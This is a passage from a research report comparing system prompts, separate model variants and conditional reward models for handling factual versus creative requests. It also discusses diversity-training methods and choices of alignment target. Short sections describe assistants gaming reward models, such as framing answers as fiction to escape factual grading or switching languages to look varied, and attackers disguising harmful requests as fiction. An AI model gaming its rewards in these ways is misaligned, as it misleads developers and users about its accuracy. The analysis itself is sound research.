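Microsoft removed the choice from Copilot in 2024. In the forum thread *Copilot chat "Styles" missing* (2024), a Microsoft employee said the aim was a simpler experience, and that users could ask for a tone in their prompt. In another thread, *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a user reported that Microsoft's support staff had said the company wanted Copilot to choose the right model itself. Another user replied that it was choosing the wrong one and giving only creative answers. One complaint isn't enough to estimate how often Copilot chooses the wrong model, but giving creative answers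 is the kind of failure that matters most for factual requests.

OpenAI came close to offering a separate model for fiction in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new model that he said was good at creative writing. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI takes aim at authors with a new AI model*, he said he was not yet sure how or when OpenAI would release it. He published one sample, a 1,172-word story about AI and grief, which The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* describes as divisive. Because the company chose the story, it is weak evidence of the model's quality, and a single story can't show how varied the model's writing is.

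The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons before answering. It sorted requests mainly by difficulty, not by whether the user wanted fact or fiction. Copilot's later modes are divided the same way. Microsoft lists a quick mode, one that thinks for longer, one for studying, one for web search, and a "Smart" mode in which GPT-5 thinks deeply or quickly depending on the task. On its support page, Microsoft recommends Smart mode for both reliable insights and creative problem-solving.

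In January 2026 Sam Altman acknowledged that writing had gotten worse in GPT-5.2, a general model. Users had complained that its prose was harder to read than GPT-4.5's, and Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his answer, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

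Altman blamed limited resources, not damage to the model's prose from training on code, so his admission doesn't show that one model can't do both. A company with too few people to work on writing would have the same shortage if the writing model were separate. Altman expected the future to be mostly very good general-purpose models, and said that even models focused on coding should write well. ifanr's *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (2026), a hands-on test from November, found GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design but still weak at writing.

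The models that OpenAI sells in late 2026 differ mainly in capability, speed and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the two models as faster and more affordable than GPT-6 Astra and trained with similar methods. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026), the company's October guide calls the choice of model an "intelligence/price tradeoff". It recommends Astra for the hardest reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol for complex coding, research and computer use, and Luna for everyday, repeated tasks. These recommendations take purpose into account, but none of the three models is set aside for fiction or for factual work.

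### When a router cancels the gain

A router's mistakes can cancel the gains from specialization. Suppose a developer takes an assistant that answers 90% of factual requests correctly and replaces it with two variants. The factual variant answers 91% correctly, while the creative variant answers only 70% correctly when factual requests are sent to it by mistake. These figures are invented, but a one-point gain is plausible for an assistant that is already good.

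With a perfect router, 1,000 factual requests produce 910 correct answers instead of 900. If the router sends 5% of them to the creative variant, the factual variant answers 864.5 of its 950 correctly and the creative variant 35 of its 50. The total is 899.5, which eliminates the gain. If the router missends 15%, the total falls to 878.5, clearly below 900.

In general, let $a_0$ be the single assistant's accuracy, $a_F$ the factual variant's, $a_C$ the creative variant's accuracy on factual requests, and $\varepsilon$ the share of factual requests that the router misdirects. Separation improves accuracy only if

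$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a_F + \varepsilon\,a_C > a_0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{a_F - a_0}{a_F - a_C}.$$

In the example the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The limit is much higher when the gain is larger. The steering experiment by Glazer and colleagues can stand in for a pair of variants. The more accurate model in it scored 54.2% when steered away from creativity, 50.2% without steering and 44.0% when steered towards creativity. The limit is then 4.0/10.2, or about 39%, so even a poor router would do better than a single model.

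Routers are probably good enough for clear cases. Commercial models already sort most requests correctly into the eight categories of *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, and separating factual requests from creative ones should be easier. A developer can also have the router send every doubtful request to the factual variant, because the creative variant may give a false date, which is worse than the dull story the factual variant may write. If the router then misdirects only 1% of factual requests, the example gives 908 correct answers and keeps most of the gain, but more people who want a story get one from the factual variant.

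Average performance doesn't show which requests go wrong. A router will probably make most of its mistakes on ambiguous requests like "Tell me about the founding of Rome". A student who receives a confident retelling of the legend may not notice the mistake.

### Testing, mixed requests and shared skills

Each variant needs its own safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the evaluations for an October 2026 update to two existing models, including tests for jailbreaks, medical and mental health questions, users under 18, hallucinations and deception. A company that split each model into a factual and a creative variant would have to run these tests on twice as many models. It would also have to test the router, since an attacker could disguise a dangerous request as fiction to reach the creative variant if that one were easier to trick.

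Merging makes the problem worse, because tests of the original models don't apply to the merged ones. Sumita and colleagues warn that their merged models may lose some of the tuned model's safety behaviour, since the higher layers come from a base model that lacks it. A developer who offered all 31 versions of LLaMA 2 would have to test each one.

Some requests need both variants. A story that teaches a class how the Romans elected their consuls, for example, needs an invented plot and an accurate account of the voting procedure. A router that chooses one variant per request loses the strengths of the other. The developer could have the creative variant write a draft and the factual variant correct it, but that takes two passes, and the factual variant would have to identify which sentences are meant to be true.

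Separation may also prevent one skill from helping another. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained a single model to insert markers into its own text, each starting a passage written more like a base model's. Annotators found its stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases. The researchers then trained both models on mathematics with the same reinforcement learning. The model that had learned to write creatively scored about 5 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 4% higher on problems from the AMC, an American school competition.

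A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and a model that tries more approaches finds more that succeed. A factual variant that never learned to vary its answers would miss this benefit, at least in mathematics, though the result doesn't show that creative training improves the recall of facts. *CreativeInstruct* also weakens the case for running two models. Its single model wrote stories at least as varied as those from systems that combine several models, with no loss of quality.

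## Reward models that change their standard with the request

A developer can train one assistant and still judge its answers by different standards during training. A conditional reward model does this by computing a score $r(x, y, c)$, where $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer and $c$ is a label for the purpose, such as "factual" or "creative", that sets the standard. An ordinary reward model doesn't receive this label and would have to infer the purpose.

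### One reward model with several instructions

An early large-scale example is InternLM2, a family of open models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model designed to handle conflicting preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta had used separate reward models for this in Llama 2, which takes more computing power and slows training. Cai and colleagues instead trained one reward model and put a different system prompt before each kind of comparison. They built it from a version of InternLM2 that had already learned to follow instructions, so it could treat the system prompt as another instruction. They trained it on up to 2.4 million preference pairs from areas including conversation, articles, poetry, summaries, code and mathematics.

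The training loss is a variation on the Bradley-Terry one. If $P = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ is the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins, each pair contributes

$$-\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\; P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)^{2} \log P.$$

The factor in front reduces the influence of easy pairs. It is 0.64 when $P$ is 0.6 and 0.01 when $P$ is 0.95, while a pair the model gets wrong keeps its full weight. A second, smaller term, $-\log(r+5) - \log(5-r)$, keeps every score $r$ between −5 and 5. This term also pulls scores towards zero, so the developers don't have to readjust reinforcement learning for each new reward model.

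To test the system prompts, the researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same mixture of data, one with the prompts and one without. The table shows how often each version agreed with the labels in public datasets.

| Test comparisons | Without system prompts | With system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first set | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| Helpfulness, second set | 64.5% | 67.0% |
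| Harmlessness | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Reddit replies | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Steps in mathematics problems | 72.1% | 77.2% |

The gains are smallest for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which motivated the method. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that requests in those datasets already show which criterion applies, which probably explains the small gains. The gains are larger for summaries and Reddit replies, perhaps because the system prompt identifies whose taste the judgments reflect. None of the tests involves a conflict between factual and creative purposes, so they only indirectly support using the method for that conflict.

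During reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues added the system prompt for the request's domain just before the reward model scored each answer, so the assistant never saw it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter assistant's writing score on AlignBench, a Chinese test marked from 1 to 10, rose from 6.25 to 7.73. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.7%. These results are what a single assistant should achieve, but the report has no comparison run with an ordinary reward model, so the writing gain may not be due to the conditional one. AlignBench also scores answers one at a time, so it can't detect repetition across answers.

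### Two answers and two labels

The request "Tell me about the founding of Rome" shows what a label adds. Suppose judges compare only the accurate answer and the she-wolf's story. Judges with a factual purpose choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, judges with a creative purpose choose the story 90% of the time, and there are equally many of each. Bradley-Terry training would then give these scores:

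| Answer | No label | Label "factual" | Label "creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Imaginative | 0 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Predicted chance that the accurate answer wins | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The model can do no better than predict a tie between an accurate answer and a story unless a label marks the request as factual or creative. Given that label, the same weights score the accurate answer higher for factual requests and the story higher for creative ones.

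A weighted sum of scores with fixed weights can't change its standard with the request. Suppose one model scores accuracy, another scores invention, and the developer adds the weighted results. If an accurate answer gets 3 for accuracy and 0 for invention, and a story gets the reverse, the quality with the larger weight determines which response wins for every user. A conditional reward model behaves as if the weights changed with the label. Separate reward models for facts and fiction could produce the same scores, but each would have to learn from its own comparisons what a clear paragraph looks like.

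The assistant has to know the purpose too. If it sees neither a label nor a clue in the request, training maximizes the average score over the possible purposes, and the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_c P(c \mid x)\, r(x,y,c)\Big),$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is how often the request comes with each label. With an even split, the accurate answer and the story both average zero. A mixed answer that scores 0.5 under either label would gain a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148, over both of them when $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward model has learned two standards, but the assistant still learns the compromise.

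InternLM2's training has this weakness, though it hardly matters for a request like the bear story, whose wording makes its purpose clear. For ambiguous requests, the developer would have to put the label in the assistant's own input, both in training and in use. A user who leaves it out would probably get the compromise, or a response suited to whichever purpose was more common in training.

### Several qualities at once

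Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, gave the label to the model that produces the output. They worked with image generators, where one picture may be more attractive than another but match the user's description less well. If judges prefer the more attractive picture overall, ordinary DPO reinforces its poor match to the description along with its attractiveness.

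Their method, MCDPO, records a separate result for each quality. For a preferred picture $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, $\gamma_i$ is 1 if the preferred picture is better on quality $i$, −1 if it is worse, and 0 for a tie. The model receives these results as an input, and the probability it should learn is

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid \gamma) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i\,\big(r_i(y_w) - r_i(y_l)\big)\Big).$$

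Suppose the preferred picture is 2 points more attractive and matches the description 1 point less well, with both weights at 1. An ordinary sum gives a gap of 2 − 1 = 1. When the model also receives the result for each quality as input, the gap is 2 + 1 = 3, because the model is learning what "more attractive, worse match" looks like. The same pair also trains the opposite case, with the pictures and results swapped. A user generating a picture can then ask for a win on both qualities.

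Jang and colleagues randomly set some of the results to zero during training so that an easily learned quality would not dominate. MCDPO trained only on conflicting pairs did better than ordinary DPO trained on a random sample. That fits Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's finding that reward models have difficulty separating qualities that usually occur together, since in a conflicting pair neither response is better on every quality.

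A language model could in principle use accuracy and invention as its two qualities, aiming for a win on accuracy when a user asks for the date of a battle and a win on invention when a user asks for a story about a bear. Developers would need a verdict on each quality for every pair of answers, which takes more work than asking which answer is better. Jang and colleagues tested only images, so their results don't show whether the separation would work as well for text.

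### Scoring guides for each request

Labelling each request as either factual or creative is too coarse for a story that teaches a class how the Romans elected their consuls. A more detailed approach is to write a scoring guide, or rubric, for each request and have a model mark the answer against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends weighting the criteria, and says that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model writes the criteria for each request and gives each a weight from 1 to 3.

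For the teacher's request, a guide might include these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Dull, accurate story | Lively story with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consuls serve for one year | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| An assembly of citizens elects them | 3 | Yes | No |
| The plot contains a surprise | 2 | No | Yes |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The accurate story wins, but the lively story would win by 5 to 4 if each fact had a weight of 2 and the surprise a weight of 3. *Focal Reward* (2026) treats this step of combining many verdicts into one number as a separate problem.

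*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) offers a partial solution by separating hard rules from principles. Breaking a hard rule makes an answer unacceptable, while a principle can be satisfied to some degree. If getting the election procedure right is a hard rule, a story that gets it wrong is unacceptable however good its plot is. The method also drops any criterion that substantially different good answers couldn't all meet. For the bear story, it would keep "the bear goes to the beach" but drop "the bear befriends a crab". This keeps the guide from imposing one plot, though it doesn't reward the assistant for using several.

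The more basic objection is that nobody can set the right criteria for open-ended writing in advance. According to *RARE* (2026), fixed criteria can stop distinguishing between answers as the model's output changes. Once every story has a surprise ending, for example, a criterion that rewards one no longer helps. RARE replaces such criteria during training and keeps the rest. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that methods of this kind usually leave the scoring and weighting procedure unchanged, so they solve only part of the problem.

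A reward model may also choose the right answer by the wrong standard. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that explain their choices in words, and found that even leading models gave flawed explanations for 20–30% of their correct choices. In one example, a model compares two accounts of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct and picks the better-structured one. A human judge picked the same account because the other contained historical errors. Checking only which answer won would therefore overstate how well a reward model applies a factual standard. Training improved when the researchers also rewarded explanations that matched a human judge's main points.

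### Rewarding a set of answers

None of these standards can reward variety when applied to one answer at a time, because a good story's score doesn't drop when the assistant repeats it. Adding the label "creative" may raise the scores of unusual stories, but the assistant can still pick one and repeat it.

A reward for a whole set of answers can change this. Suppose the assistant writes the first story with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, and the first scores $g$ higher. Training draws two answers at a time and adds a bonus $b$ if they differ. Ignoring the KL penalty and the second story's score, which doesn't depend on $p$, the expected reward is

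$$g\,p + 2b\,p(1-p), \qquad \text{which is highest at } p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{4b}$$

or at $p = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. With a gap of 0.3 and a bonus of 1, the best $p$ is 0.575, so the assistant writes both stories often. Under the usual objective with $\beta$ at 0.1, the same gap gave the better story 95% of the answers.

The formula also shows why the bonus should depend on the request. The assistant settles on one answer only when $g$ is at least $2b$. A reward model that strongly prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" meets this condition. If a reward model can't distinguish the right answer to an obscure question from a wrong one, $g$ will be too small and the bonus will encourage different guesses.

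*SPIRAL* (2026) describes how such training can credit individual answers. In the simplest version, every answer in a set receives the same reward. A finer method credits each answer with the average reward of the sets it belongs to. For example, three of four stories might be about a crab and one about a lost kite. If the stories are scored in pairs and only mixed pairs earn the bonus, the kite story earns it in all three of its pairs, while each crab story earns it in only one of three.

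In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model gives several answers in one reply and earns a reward for each one that belongs to a set of correct answers. This suits "Name some Spanish-speaking countries" but is risky when only one answer is correct, because the model then gets full marks if any answer on its list is right, as when it lists Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne for the capital of Australia.

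### Preferring rare, good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced a simpler method, DivPO, that keeps ordinary preference pairs and changes which answers go into them. The model writes several answers to a request and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer is the most unusual one above a quality threshold, and the rejected answer is the least unusual one below a threshold. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

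Later tests of DivPO have given conflicting results. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that DivPO raised the effective number of different answers to open-ended requests from 1.83 to 2.86 on Qwen3-8B. But Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, found changes of 0%, −6% and −4% in functional diversity on three other models. They argue that a narrowed model rarely writes unusual answers, so there are few to select. When they asked Qwen3-4B ten times for a monster for an underground game, it produced ten nearly identical translucent child spirits. Their version of DivPO also treated less probable text as more unusual, which may favour odd wording over new ideas.

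Samuel and colleagues criticize post-training for judging one response at a time. Their method, ReDiPO, brings back answers from the base model. The base model and the tuned model each write 16 answers, and the tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style without changing the idea. The researchers remove unsafe and poor answers, then pair answers of similar quality and prefer the one that is less like its nearest neighbour in the set, so each comparison reflects variety more than quality.

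| Model | Distinct answers out of ten, before | After ReDiPO | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.56 | 6.00 | 8.78 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.57 | 7.43 | 8.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5.16 | 7.42 | 8.79 |

The models mostly kept their other abilities, although LLaMA's accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%. None of the benchmarks measured whether the models still answered factual questions consistently. This is a serious omission because the preference for unusual answers applies even when the user doesn't want variety.

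Samuel and colleagues also provide evidence that training for variety can affect a model's other behavior. They applied the version of DPO that Chung and colleagues designed for creative writing to Qwen3-4B. It produced a higher number of distinct answers than ReDiPO, 6.83 against 5.88 on the same training requests. But the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 4.2% to 29.6%, and its accuracy on precise instructions fell from 81.7% to 56.6%. The method wasn't meant for a general assistant, but the result shows why a developer might want to limit such training to requests that need variety.

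*Forty Shades of Blue* uses a method called MoDA, in which control text switches variety on. During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six roles, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and the model answers each request once in every role. An answer earns a bonus for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request. After training, developers include the roles when they want variety and leave them out for questions such as when Einstein was born.

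The threshold matters because a weighted sum of quality and variety is easy to exploit. Suppose nonsense scores 0 for quality and 1 for variety, while a sensible, fairly unusual answer scores 1 and 0.5. If variety has a weight of 10, nonsense gets a total of 10 and the sensible answer gets 6. In the researchers' experiments, a low weight added little variety, and higher weights reduced accuracy when the roles were turned on. Albalak and colleagues tried multiplying the two scores, which would also give nonsense zero.

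With the roles on, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's effective number of answers from 1.83 to 4.40. With the roles off, MMLU accuracy was 81.0%, down from 82.0% before training. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose from 22.2% to 57.9%. This probably overstates the improvement in knowledge, because the original model already scored 64.9% when it could write out its reasoning first. On another model, GLM-4-9B, TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 44.8% to 34.5%.

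The variety of MoDA's answers could also be better. When asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model always named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. MoDA named six different books, but four had "night" in their titles. One of these, Michael Connelly's thriller *The Night Fire*, is a doubtful answer.

### Markers and annotations inside the text

Sahu and colleagues trained a model to switch between two styles within an answer by writing markers around its more creative passages. It learned this from 12,000 answers that a base model and a tuned model had written together, with markers around the base model's parts. Switching within an answer might suit a historical novel better than using one label for the whole request.

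The paper says the method doesn't sacrifice quality, but its results are more mixed. A reward model trained on judgments of writing gave higher scores to the new versions of four of the five models. But an AI judge rated all five new versions' stories less relevant to the prompt, with Llama's score falling from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. The markers also tend to cover words the base model was uncertain about. These could include a date in a historical novel, and the paper doesn't test whether the creative passages get real facts wrong.

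Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start earlier, in the training of the base model. They add short tags to its training text that describe features such as topic, location and characters, so the model learns a wide range of tags along with the text. When it later learns from example answers, it sees the tags for each answer but gets no training on predicting them. In use, the model first writes its own tags and then a reply that fits them. If $z$ stands for the tags, this amounts to

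$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z),$$

where $R$, the choice of subject matter, comes from the base model and $Q$, the way of writing about it, comes from post-training.

The researchers measured the variety of stories by the entropy of features such as setting, genre and main character. In their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the base version scored 8.56, ordinary training on example answers reduced this to 6.88, and training with tags gave 8.30. The tags prevented about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% with ordinary training.

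When the same model skipped the tags when writing, its score fell to 7.01. This suggests that a developer could simply let the model write tags for stories and skip them for facts. The main obstacle is the cost of training a new base model, which would be necessary because adding tags only after the base model was finished gave little benefit. The experiments also stopped at training on example answers, and later preference tuning could narrow the choice of tags unless developers protected it during that stage too.

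### Asking for a level of factuality

A label can also be a number. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write biographies in which at least a stated share of the claims is correct. A user might accept 80% to get more detail, or ask for 100%.

To make the training examples, the model first writes a biography without a target. GPT-4 splits it into separate claims, and the model estimates how likely each one is to be true. The researchers remove the least certain claims until the remainder meets the target when checked against Wikipedia. Suppose the target is 80%, seven of ten claims are correct, and the two least certain are both wrong. Removing one leaves 7 of 9 correct, or 78%, and removing both leaves 7 of 8, or 88%, which meets the target. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a paragraph, and the model learns to write that paragraph when given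 the request and the target.

The table shows how often the biographies met each target. The model was Mistral-7B, and the test covered 183 people and other subjects that weren't in the training data.

| Method | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

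Stating the target number in the prompt did not help until the model was trained to use it. Even after training, most biographies missed their target. Oddly, the strictest target had the highest success rate, probably because the model wrote much shorter biographies for it, and a few safe claims can easily all be right.

Gong and colleagues studied only English biographies and one fairly small model. Their label controls caution within factual writing, so it wouldn't indicate when a model should invent a plot. But it has an advantage over InternLM2's system prompts, because the assistant is trained with the label and the user can set it afterwards.

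### Wrong labels and loose standards

Random labelling mistakes in training do less damage than a router's mistakes in use. The scores of the two answers about Rome differ by 2.2 under either label. If a share $\varepsilon$ of factual requests is labelled "creative", the accurate answer's average advantage is $2.2\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. With 10% of the labels wrong, it falls to 1.76. At $\beta = 1$, an assistant that started with no preference would then favour the accurate answer by about 6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. A stronger training signal could make up the difference. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if the labelling program treats every request that begins "Tell me about" as creative, the assistant learns to invent facts whenever it sees those words.

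The reward model may also ignore a correct label, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models largely did when the type of request always matched the criterion in training. A developer who assigns one system prompt to each domain, as Cai and colleagues did, creates the same perfect match. The reward model can then infer the standard from the request and fit the training data without learning what the label means. Preventing this would require training data in which some requests appear under both labels, with judgments for each.

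Some requests, such as Dhingra's question about managing chronic pain, can't be correctly labeled as just "factual" or "creative." A scoring guide for that question can include criteria for both fixed safety facts and a range of treatments.

Reinforcement learning will also produce answers that exploit the looser standard. If the program that assigns labels reads the answer as well as the request, an assistant that doesn't know the name of a hotel could escape the factual standard by opening with "Imagine a small hotel by the sea". The label should therefore depend on the request alone, as the scoring guides do in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*.

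Even with the right label, the assistant can raise its score without giving a better answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* had to penalize answers that gained variety by switching languages or getting longer. A survey of reward models, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), warns that models may exploit gaps in a scoring guide or mistakes by the judge.

Cai and colleagues looked for such shortcuts after each of three rounds of training. They found that 20 to 100 new preference pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a particular shortcut. This works for shortcuts that someone notices, but a made-up election rule in an otherwise charming story about Rome is much easier to miss than an answer that switches language halfway through.

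## What the three designs imply for choosing an alignment target

An assistant's alignment target is whatever its developer trains it to satisfy. A reward model that accepts an invented bear but rejects an invented election rule applies a standard that somebody chose. Steering, separate variants and conditional rewards each assume a different target and give a different person control over it.

### Five candidate targets

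The simplest target is average approval, where the assistant should give the answer judges like best on average. Developers get this target by default when they pool everyone's comparisons in one reward model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that people's choices are not a sufficient guide, because preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A judge who prefers the answer "Sydney" because they think it is the capital of Australia has a misinformed preference. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what is available, as readers might come to like crab stories if assistants never wrote anything else.

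A second candidate is the user's intent. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates intentions from instructions, since an assistant that took instructions literally could answer a request for a bear story with one dull sentence. He also argues that intentions can be faulty even when the user expresses them clearly, and that an assistant often has to act when nobody has formed one. Someone who asks for a bear story usually has no plot in mind, so their intent doesn't determine which plot the assistant should choose, or whether it should choose a different one for the next user.

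Gabriel favours values, such as moral beliefs and principles, over instructions, intentions and preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to train on. It defines them more narrowly, as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people which criteria mattered in choices they have made. A parent choosing a story might say that it should leave the child with something to wonder about, and a developer learns more from that reason than from the parent's choice alone.

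The third candidate is the norms of the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its job, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. On their view, preference judgments are only data about those standards. If judges prefer a fluently stated wrong date to a correct one, their preference is poor evidence of what a good assistant does, and the developer has reason to overrule them, which it would not have if the target were average approval. A version of this target uses the norms of each kind of discourse, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish for science and creative exchange. Somebody still has to say what the norms are when people disagree about them.

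One option is for the developer to publish written principles describing how the assistant should behave and train it to follow them. This option competes less directly with the other candidate targets than they do with each other, because the principles can include instructions to follow the user's intent or the norms of a role. Publishing the principles also gives outsiders a text they can read and criticize.

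The last candidate is a spread of answers that represents many people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a request, a steerable one faithfully adopts a perspective when told to, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Steerable pluralism is close to following the user's intent, so only the Overton and distributional forms produce a spread.

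Distributional and Overton models behave very differently on facts. If 30% of a population believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a distributional model of that population would say "Sydney" 30% of the time. An Overton model would say only "Canberra", because no other answer is reasonable. The Overton form is less suited to the bear story, since no reply can hold every reasonable story, while a distributional model that varied as much as a population of good writers would give twenty users a fair range. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary alignment training is already compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer replies tend to include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give a range of views directly, where an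 earlier system combined a general model with several community-specific ones. Both approaches put the variety within each reply, so thirty pupils could still receive the same one.

### Who sets the standard

Steering a model with system prompts assumes that the alignment target is the user's intent, but a product usually has two parties giving instructions. The operator, meaning the business that builds the product, writes the system prompt, and the user types the request. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steerable pluralism with user sovereignty and treats the model as a "steerable container" for values. This fits a user who writes their own system prompt. A travel site's customer has only the control the operator allows, and may never see the system prompt. Where neither party has given instructions, the model falls back on what it learned in training, which may well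 be average approval.

Separate variants suit an alignment target based on the norms of each model's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that narrow systems need criteria specific to their task, and a model tuned only for fiction is such a system. The developer sets the standard by deciding which variants to build and what each one learns. Users can at most pick a variant, and Microsoft took away even that choice when it removed Copilot's modes. The developer's choice of roles also determines which needs go unmet. With one factual and one creative variant, the historical novelist has to choose between a model that is good at dates and one that is good at scenes.

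Conditional rewards require written principles, even if the principle is a single word such as "creative". The designers of the labels and scoring guides decide which purposes exist and how much each criterion counts. The judges who supply the comparisons still matter, but they apply the designers' standard. Users have no say unless the developer also gives the assistant the label as an input, as Gong and colleagues did with their factuality targets.

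All three designs can end up targeting average approval, though none of them has to. This happens when the system prompt is vague, the variant is general-purpose or the label is missing, because the model is then left with one pooled standard.

### One request in three designs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a story in which Marie Curie explains radium to a child, then list which details are true. The assistant can invent the child, the room and the conversation. The list consists of assertions, so it should be correct. It should also be complete, because the user will take any true detail left out of it for an invention.

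Some of the facts are easy to get wrong. Marie and Pierre Curie announced in 1898 that they had discovered radium in an ore called pitchblende. Marie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on radiation, and her 1911 prize in Chemistry recognized the discovery of radium. A story could easily have her tell the child that she won the 1903 prize for radium, or hold up a glowing tube and call it harmless. A character may call radium harmless, but it is dangerous, so the list has to omit or correct that claim.

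With a system prompt, the developer can write "Invent freely in stories, but list as true only what you are sure of." This works fairly naturally, because the user's wording marks where the standard changes, and the model has the whole story in its input when it starts the list. It fails when the developer had only one kind of request in mind. A story app's instruction to invent freely also covers the list, and a reference site's instruction to be cautious may produce a story that reads like a lecture. If the model has just written in the story that the 1903 prize was for radium, it may also repeat the claim as true in the list to stay consistent.

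With separate variants, a router that reads the request once must choose between a good story and a good list. The developer can avoid this by having the fiction variant write the story and the factual variant check it. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal when checking, because one wrong verdict makes the whole list wrong. Suppose the story has eight checkable details and the errors are independent. If a general assistant judges each detail correctly 95% of the time, the whole list is right with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. A factual variant at 98% would get 85% of lists right, and a fiction variant at 90% would get 43%. These figures are invented, but they show why splitting the request is worthwhile. The factual variant also has no need to stay consistent with the story, since another model wrote it. It still has to work out which sentences the user wants checked, such as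 the line about the tube but not the child's name, which makes no claim about the world.

A conditional reward model with a single label fails on this request for the same reason as the router. With a scoring guide, the developer can grade the story on its quality and make a correct, complete list a hard rule. One assistant then learns to do both jobs in one reply, with no router and no second pass. But the assistant can satisfy the hard rule most safely by writing a story with only one well-known fact and listing that fact. To prevent this, the guide would also have to require the story to explain what radium is and where it came from. The grader must also get the facts right, because a reward model that makes the same mistake about the 1903 prize would give the wrong list full marks.

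In all three designs, twenty users could still get the same story about a curious girl and a glowing tube. Preventing this requires a method that works across answers, such as random choices made outside the model or a reward for the whole set of answers.

The table compares the designs more generally. The entries combine the evidence on each design with some judgment, particularly on cost.

| | System prompts | Separate variants | Conditional reward model |
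|---|---|---|---|
| Misread requests | The model applies the wrong instruction, but the user can often correct it in the next message | The wrong model answers the whole request; the router can send doubtful cases to the factual variant | Random labelling errors weaken the training; systematic ones teach a bad habit |
| Mixed requests | Good if the prompt covers both parts | Poor unless the product splits the request and uses two passes | Good with a scoring guide for the request, poor with one label |
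| Cost | Low: a longer input for each request | High: training and safety tests for every variant, plus a router | High in training, for labels, guides and extra judgments; low in use |
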